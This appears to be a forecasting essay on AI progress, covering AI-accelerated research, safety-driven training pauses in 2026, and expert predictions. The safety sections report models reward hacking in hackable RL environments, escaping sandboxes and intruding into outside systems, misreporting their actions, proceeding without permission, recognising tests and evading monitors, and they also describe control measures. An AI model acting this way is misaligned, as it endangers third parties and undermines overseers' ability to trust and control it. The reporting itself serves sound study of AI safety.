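The same arithmetic applies to researchers' time, and could explain how staff can feel 12 times as productive while the company's models improve only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take half as long. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the whole job would be only 2.2 times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to take over more of the work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*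 (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Exaggerated self-reports could also explain much of the gap between 12 and 2.

Progress might also stay narrow. A system could keep improving at designing algorithms, writing code and proving theorems without becoming much better at work that is hard to score. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, but they add that a narrow system might discover a method that improves everything else, such as a way to learn from very few examples.

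### What AI contributes to AI research

Most of the figures on AI's contribution come from the companies that sell it. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress because AI makes it easy to write long programs. The company also compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, while the company's 2025 models did so 50% of the time.

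People also misjudge how much AI helps them. A 2025 study by Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. The tools have improved a great deal since then. Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figures from Anthropic's staff.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing to an outside measurement. A small team spent 11 weeks studying company data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it tokens and access to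 their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's public account may have been too cautious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks they posed were low.

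Tests of AI agents working alone suggest more modest gains. In July 2026, METR published a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly stopped improving after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work on the same problem cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches and then find very little more.

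Other tests support this. Anthropic and OpenAI reported, in documents published with their models, that the models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program but seldom solve complex debugging problems. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra (2026) let language models attempt four research projects and found them weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had rated AI-generated research ideas highly, so ideas that seem good to reviewers may still fail when someone tries them.

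Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. The choice of productivity figures could explain much of this difference. If AI had made researchers 1.4 to 2 times as productive over 16 ECI points, as in METR's survey, each point would add only 2% to 4% to their productivity, and the loop would have to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

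Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists Naam's main objections. Three of them are that AI completes only short pieces of research in OpenAI's data, that each gain in capability adds less speed than the last, and that continued progress takes exponentially more compute and money. His fourth objection, that progress showed no sign of accelerating, now looks weaker because he wrote in September 2026, before METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic.

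Running more agents may not make up for a weak loop. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that extra agents help solve many problems quickly but add little on the hardest ones, where the gains diminish fast and may stop altogether. He admits there is less experimental data than he would like.

Patel disagrees with the sceptics, arguing that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at, in which a persistent solver with many techniques can produce many modest results. His argument has some support from the history of algorithmic progress, most of which Genewein and colleagues attribute to many small changes, and a smaller part to breakthroughs like the transformer. But improvements to AI are harder to check than proofs, which a computer can check without training a model. Testing an improvement may take a large training run, because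 a change that works in a small run can fail in a large one.

### Whether AI research is running short of different ideas

Research might also get harder because too many people work on the same approach. Lu and colleagues looked for signs of this in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the main keywords in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly researchers' attention was spread across them. The coefficient is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It was roughly flat until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025.

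Over the same years, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%. Of about 919,000 moves researchers made between subfields, 54% ended in AI. Peer reviewers' average confidence in their judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Lu and colleagues suggest that editors find it harder to match papers with real experts.

Lu and colleagues tracked ideas by counting nouns in papers. A noun counts as an established idea once it appears in at least 10 papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that level. New ideas surged after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, then became rarer. Each breakthrough raised the number of ideas the field could support, but the number in use later fell below that limit, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Lu and colleagues also see an early decline since large language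 models arrived, but say the period is too short for a firm conclusion.

They argue that a successor to today's methods would have to combine ideas that the current approach has not absorbed, and that a field that converges on one approach uses up its supply of such ideas. This fits Sutskever's complaint that there are now more companies than ideas. A shortage of ideas would matter most if current methods reached their limit and developers needed a replacement.

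The evidence for a coming shortage is indirect. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) objects that nouns are not the same as ideas, since researchers can describe a new method in old words and a fashionable term can spread without any discovery. Investment and computing power also grew quickly after 2017, so the transformer may not have caused the narrowing by itself. Published papers leave out much of the work inside AI companies, which produced many of the recent advances. AI capabilities improved rapidly while attention narrowed, so concentration has not yet held back progress with current methods. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be an efficient way to develop an approach that already works.

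## Whether unsolved safety problems will hold up new systems

If AI speeds up AI research, developers may build capable models faster than they learn to control them. A developer with enough chips, enough data and a working method could then still be unable to train a model further, or release it, without serious risk. Most older forecasts left this limit out. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the largest feasible training run accounted for power, chips, data and communication delays, but not for whether the developer could control the resulting model.

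### Control as an engineering problem

A useful model has to do what the user asked without taking further steps that nobody approved. Reinforcement learning can undermine this because it reinforces any cheating that the grader misses, including on tasks that no model could pass honestly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments (scored practice tasks) that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model was willing to take harmful actions to get a high score. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

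Developers also have to contain models during training and tests, so they run them in sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated from other systems. But a sandbox is software, so a model that is good at finding flaws in software may find a way out. OpenAI therefore also monitors its models, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

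Finally, developers have to verify that a model behaves well, but their tests can miss problems. Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed that summer. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to an OpenAI document quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

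A pause to repair a sandbox can end once the sandbox works, whereas a political slowdown lasts until governments or companies decide to end it, whatever the state of the technology. In practice the two overlap, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a developer could choose to keep training in an insecure sandbox. A model that ignores its instructions is closer to a purely technical limit, because even a developer that cared nothing for safety would have trouble selling it.

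### What developers stopped in 2026

Most of the dates below come from the two companies' own posts, including OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Developer | What it stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | April | About a month |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | After an incident in July | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | More than two weeks |
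| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Cancelled |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of new frontier models | Reported on 1 December | Six weeks |

OpenAI's first pause followed a security test in which its agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into other companies' systems. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the pause, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, although that model was not involved in the incident.

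After its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, along with some reinforcement learning. By 31 August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the reinforcement learning, though some high-risk environments still needed a manual review.

Anthropic's longer interruption came in the spring, when it was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, because a person had to judge every one that the automatic checks flagged. During the April freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. In a separate security effort that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reassigned some pretraining and RL researchers, and stopped developing most new product features. None of this would appear in a list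 of training pauses, but it took skilled people away from building new models.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

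OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models whose training it had paused. In an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman described the cancellation as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more RL, so the pretraining was not wasted. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

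Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining may differ from the other delays. The company said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Without a stated technical reason, the delay looks more like a deliberate slowdown.

### Delays of weeks

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. The table shows how such pauses would affect a time horizon that otherwise doubles every four months. It pessimistically assumes that all progress stops during a pause.

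| Days lost in a year | Growth of the horizon that year | Doubling time over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 times | 4.0 months |
| 25 | 6.9 times | 4.3 months |
| 50 | 6.0 times | 4.6 months |
| 100 | 4.5 times | 5.5 months |
| 200 | 2.6 times | 8.8 months |

Losing 25 days makes a difference of about 15% by the end of the year, which is well within METR's error bars of a factor of two. The real loss was probably smaller, because researchers could use the time for other work.

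Developers can also reuse some safeguards. OpenAI's rules call for halting development of a model that reaches the highest level of cyber capability they define until the company has specified adequate protections. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at that level. By 27 October, OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model at the same level, with the protections it had built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). If most safety work can be reused in this way, most of the delays of 2026 will not recur.

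### Costs that rise with capability

Each generation of models could instead need longer delays than the last. If the days lost doubled every year from 25 in 2026, they would reach 200 in 2029 and take up all of 2030. Nobody can estimate the real growth rate from a few months of pauses, but there are reasons to expect the delays to grow.

The same trait can make a model both more useful and harder to contain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that earlier models usually stopped when they ran into the limits of their environment, whereas a new model built for long tasks often kept trying, including by looking for ways around those limits. Longer tasks also leave more actions to check. Anthropic expects that as models advance, monitoring them and preventing them from cheating in reinforcement learning will get harder.

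Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If that overhead applied to an entire training run, the developer would need 1.2 times as much compute for the same result. This would mean a delay of about six weeks if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or six and a half months if it grows only 1.4-fold a year, as Nesov expects once budgets level off. An overhead of 160% would mean a delay of about eight months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one. Safety overhead would therefore cause much longer delays if it rose just as compute growth slowed.

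New rules add further steps to development. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases". A model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access, so someone must build imitation websites for agents that need practice with them.

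In September, OpenAI also published guidelines for safety cases, structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to begin or continue. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member must write a report looking for flaws in the argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. If OpenAI raises the standard towards that level, reviews will probably take longer.

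GPT-6.2 Astra's results give this reading some support. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring. In thezvi's view, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because more capable models pose harder problems and their test results are less trustworthy.

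### Competition and AI's help with safety work

Competition may keep delays short even if the problems get harder. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In November, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common industry standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra despite the weaker results on monitoring, so its release standard did not require improvement on every measure.

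But competition did not stop OpenAI from cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra while Anthropic was selling a strong rival model. Competition also does not make models follow instructions. A developer that skips safety work gets its model sooner, but its customers and other companies then bear more of the risk. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A much worse incident could lead governments to impose limits, in which case a technical problem would have caused a political slowdown.

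A more hopeful reply is that AI will do much of the safety work itself. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and ways to escape, which OpenAI fixed. The company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon.

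More capable models can also be better behaved. OpenAI gave two models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to break into nearby systems instead. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is evidence that more capable models aren't always harder to control, although weeks later GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra.

AI will probably help most reliably with containment, because an escape attempt either succeeds or fails and engineers can repeat it after a fix. Honesty is harder to check, for the same reason that RL struggles with work that has no clear right answer. Outside reviewers are still finding problems. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers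 had not verified the fixes.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He warns that capabilities might then advance faster than monitoring and safety, and wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until monitoring improves.

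### How a pause can look like a plateau

Most charts of AI progress show only models that outsiders can test. Suppose the top ECI score has been rising by 15 points a year and developers then release nothing for a year. The public record would be flat, but the next releases would help to show why:

| What happened during the year | What the next models would show |
|---|---|
| Developers kept training but released nothing | A jump of about 15 points, back to the old trend |
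| Developers stopped training | Small gains at first, then growth at about the old rate |
| Methods stopped improving | Little or no gain, even from larger training runs |

Until then, the best clue is whether developers keep producing new models. They would do so during a technical plateau, though the models would have similar scores, but not during a pause. If only one developer stalls while others using similar methods keep improving, a general technical limit is unlikely. That comparison wouldn't help if all the leading developers slowed down together, as several of their executives have proposed.

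Safety measures can distort the record of AI progress in smaller ways. A cancelled model never appears in public rankings, however capable it was. When a developer suspends evaluations, as Anthropic did, results arrive late. Safeguards can also lower a released model's scores. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might wrongly slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Testers of the public version could then mistake an interruption for a lack of ability.

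Regular measurements from inside the companies could reveal progress during a halt in releases. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives figures for log-perplexity, another name for the loss in the scaling law, on OpenAI's private code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. But outsiders can't verify these figures, which also miss gains from longer reasoning. The figures would stop falling if a developer paused pretraining, just as they would if pretraining had reached its limit.

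## What practitioners and forecasters expect, and how their predictions have fared

Outsiders can test only the models that companies release, so people inside the companies should be the first to notice if progress stalls. In autumn 2026, leaders at the largest developers said progress was speeding up. Researchers in surveys give much later dates for human-level AI, but they are rarely asked whether progress will stop.

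### What company leaders and senior researchers expect

Altman posted "There is no wall" in November 2024, while the press was reporting OpenAI's disappointment with Orion. Benchmark results since then support him. On 1 December 2026, he told an Amazon conference that progress had accelerated sharply that year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

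Other leaders describe the same acceleration but want to restrain it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. He asked developers to slow down and added that progress "will still seem fast" if they do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people.

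Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that he feared no one was prepared for "a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*). He warned of "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" (Business Today, *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*). He also expects voluntary slowdowns to become common.

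Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has moved his dates for AGI forward several times within a year. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, a higher bar than Genewein and colleagues' definition, which is based on the median person. The table combines dates from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* and The Paper, a Chinese news site.

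| When Hassabis spoke | Time until AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within 5 years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | 3 to 5 years, give or take one | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |

In ten months, the early end of Hassabis's range moved forward by about two years and the late end by about six. Part of the change may be rhetorical, because he acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously. In April, he also named computing power as the biggest bottleneck at the time, which gives the compute argument some support from an insider.

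Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and does not run a frontier developer, said in January 2026 that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly. But he called this an unlikely, minority scenario and expected advances to continue, Milmo reports in *‘We could hit a wall’*. Bengio gave no percentage, and the safety report does not rank its three possibilities for 2030.

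### Doubting scaling is different from expecting a stall

People often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) as evidence that experts expect AI progress to stop. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76% of the 475 researchers who responded thought scaling up large language models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

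A researcher could give that answer and still expect scaling to bring ten more years of large gains, though not AGI. Another could expect developers to add whatever is missing, as they added reinforcement learning. Live Science reports that respondents were hopeful about reasoning models and about combining language models with other kinds of machine learning. The question also concerned a strategy that developers no longer use on its own.

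Hassabis shares much of the respondents' doubt. In April 2026 he said that AI systems still lacked continual learning, dependable memory and consistent reasoning. He expects AGI by 2029 because he thinks researchers will solve these problems. He has also proposed a test that today's models would probably fail. As Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes it, a system would have to reach Einstein's 1905 discoveries using only what people knew in 1901.

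Altman made a similar distinction in March 2026, when he bet that someone would find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus reads this as a retreat from Altman's claim 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The bet does weaken that claim, but in the words Marcus quotes, Altman says only that a better architecture probably exists and that AI could help find it, not that progress will stop without one.

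Stanford University's AI100 project asks a panel to assess AI every five years. Its 12 members, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, published their third report on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, says they found that scaling lacked new high-quality data and that computing for frontier models was too expensive. They expect the next phase of progress to rely instead on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. This forecast is the judgment of a small panel, not a poll of the profession, and the panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

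David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, has a stronger version of this doubt. He compares building ever larger transformers to trying to reach the moon with taller ladders. If he is right and nobody finds another approach, progress towards AGI will eventually stop however much developers spend. A stall could also end the growth of compute, according to Milmo's article. Investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that advances will continue, so a stall could cause a financial crash and cut the budgets for finding another approach.

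### Why surveys give such different dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project, conducted it in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier, the combined forecast for the same question was 2060.

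The survey also asked when machines could fully take over every occupation. The combined answer was 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and that their answers depended partly on how the question was worded.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of experts, most recently in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record, expects it in 2047. The experts' two figures together imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050.

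These dates are decades later than Hassabis's, partly because of FRI's definition, which requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Falling short in a single occupation would be enough to delay that milestone, even if AI had already transformed most of the others. At the other extreme, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on, said in September 2026 that AGI had already arrived with GPT-6 Astra.

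These dates don't show how likely forecasters think a plateau is. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could foresee steady progress until then, or a burst of progress followed by 15 years without any. To learn which they expect, a survey would have to ask about something measurable, such as the chance that the best ECI score rises by less than two points in some year before 2036.

### Predictions that failed

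Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall proved wrong over the next few years. He now emphasises a narrower claim, that scaling would not lead to AGI, and says it has not done so. That claim is still unresolved, but it becomes less relevant to what developers do as they add new training stages.

Some AAAI respondents also misjudged the state of the field, saying that technical bottlenecks had made benchmark scores level off and had kept GPT-5 from appearing. The best ECI scores were rising faster at the time than they had before 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Stuart Russell, who helped organise the AAAI report, called the gains from scaling since GPT-4 "incremental and expensive", and he has been more accurate about the expense than about the size of the gains.

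Forecasters without a strong position on scaling have also underestimated AI progress. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran a paid forecasting contest that included scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% by mid-2022, and it scored about 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

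Executives tend to err in the other direction, by predicting advances too early. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, but no system released that year fits the description. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude was writing a little over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Amodei was wrong about the date but roughly right about the direction, at least at a company unusually eager to use AI.

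The two kinds of error arose partly because people were predicting different things. AI has improved at benchmark tasks faster than most forecasters expected. Executives made predictions about whole jobs or general intelligence, which also depend on judgment, reliability and how quickly people adopt the tools.

### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* is easier to score than most predictions because it gives many dated numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75% after preliminary analysis. An event that the scenario placed 24 months after its start would arrive after 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace, or after 32 months at 75%.

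The grade depends on how the predictions are combined. Averages over categories of predictions ranged from 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the second method a worse guide. They were grading their own work, although they chose the method that gave lower grades.

Later assessments of the scenario disagree. After METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, the scenario's forecasters calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of their story. That same month, Naam argued that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

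A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, so if the horizon on real work doubled every four months, AI would be 27 months behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The delay could be much longer, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks hardly moved between March and October 2026. AI progress is therefore five months ahead of the scenario when measured by the speed of model development, and more than two years behind when measured by dependable work.

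### The forecasts of November 2026

Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors have since revised their forecasts repeatedly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reason for the change was that time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half.

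By August the team had lost some confidence in that method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and their predicted dates changed only slightly.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed them a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define it as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their forecasts come partly from several extrapolations:

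| What they extrapolate | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The research speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

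The dates look consistent, but they are not independent because most depend on data from one company. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although Anthropic has already delayed pretraining.

The size of AI's effect in METR's estimate depends largely on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling in pace, it has sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Even the most aggressive of the team's August forecasts put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. With the 44% share implied by Tadepalli's argument about experimental compute, the factor is 2^0.44, or about 1.4. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so a factor of 1.4 would be only a modest surprise. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also attribute much of the acceleration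 to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

Other forecasters changed their predictions less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks forecasters should have revised their views months earlier and that some are now overreacting. Lifland's median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. That three-year change was due more to one partly redacted report than to anything else, which shows how little evidence these forecasts rested on before.

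### How much weight insiders deserve

People inside AI companies can see results that outsiders can't. thezvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Company leaders had been describing faster progress for months before METR confirmed it, and he thinks outsiders, including METR's staff, should have believed them sooner.

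Executives were right about rapid progress in 2026, but they had also promised it in years when they missed their predicted dates. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will be right whenever it happens, so the executives' success in 2026 is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems.

They also have money at stake. David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, has written that "nothing short of AGI" will justify the investments that companies now propose. Russell argues that the developers have spent too much to admit a mistake and can only commit further. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, according to ETV Bharat. These incentives are reasons to check the companies' claims, but they don't show that the claims are false.

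Amodei's proposed limits would restrict Anthropic too, and slower releases could cost it revenue, which might make his call for them seem more credible than a sales pitch. But warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse his company of hype and of seeking rules that favour it.

Redaction makes such claims harder to check. Under the terms of its assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic had removed evidence. That makes it harder for a company to hide an unwelcome conclusion, but outsiders still can't judge the reasoning behind it. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI and Google have published data on how often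 their AI agents succeed at real tasks.

Insiders also agree partly because some doubters have left. LeCun and Sutskever no longer work at large developers, so their doubts don't count as insiders' views. Selection affects academic surveys too, because most university researchers can't run experiments at frontier scale and have good reasons to work on alternatives.

Knowledge of an unreleased model helps most with predictions about the next several months, and even there it has limits. Altman remarked in December that few people had expected, at the start of 2026, that AI would tackle the hardest problems in mathematics. Progress to 2036 depends on chip factories, power supplies, investors and ideas that nobody has had yet, and designing language models gives little special insight into most of these. Nobody has a ten-year record of forecasting progress under current methods either, since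 the age of scaling began only in 2020 by Sutskever's dating.
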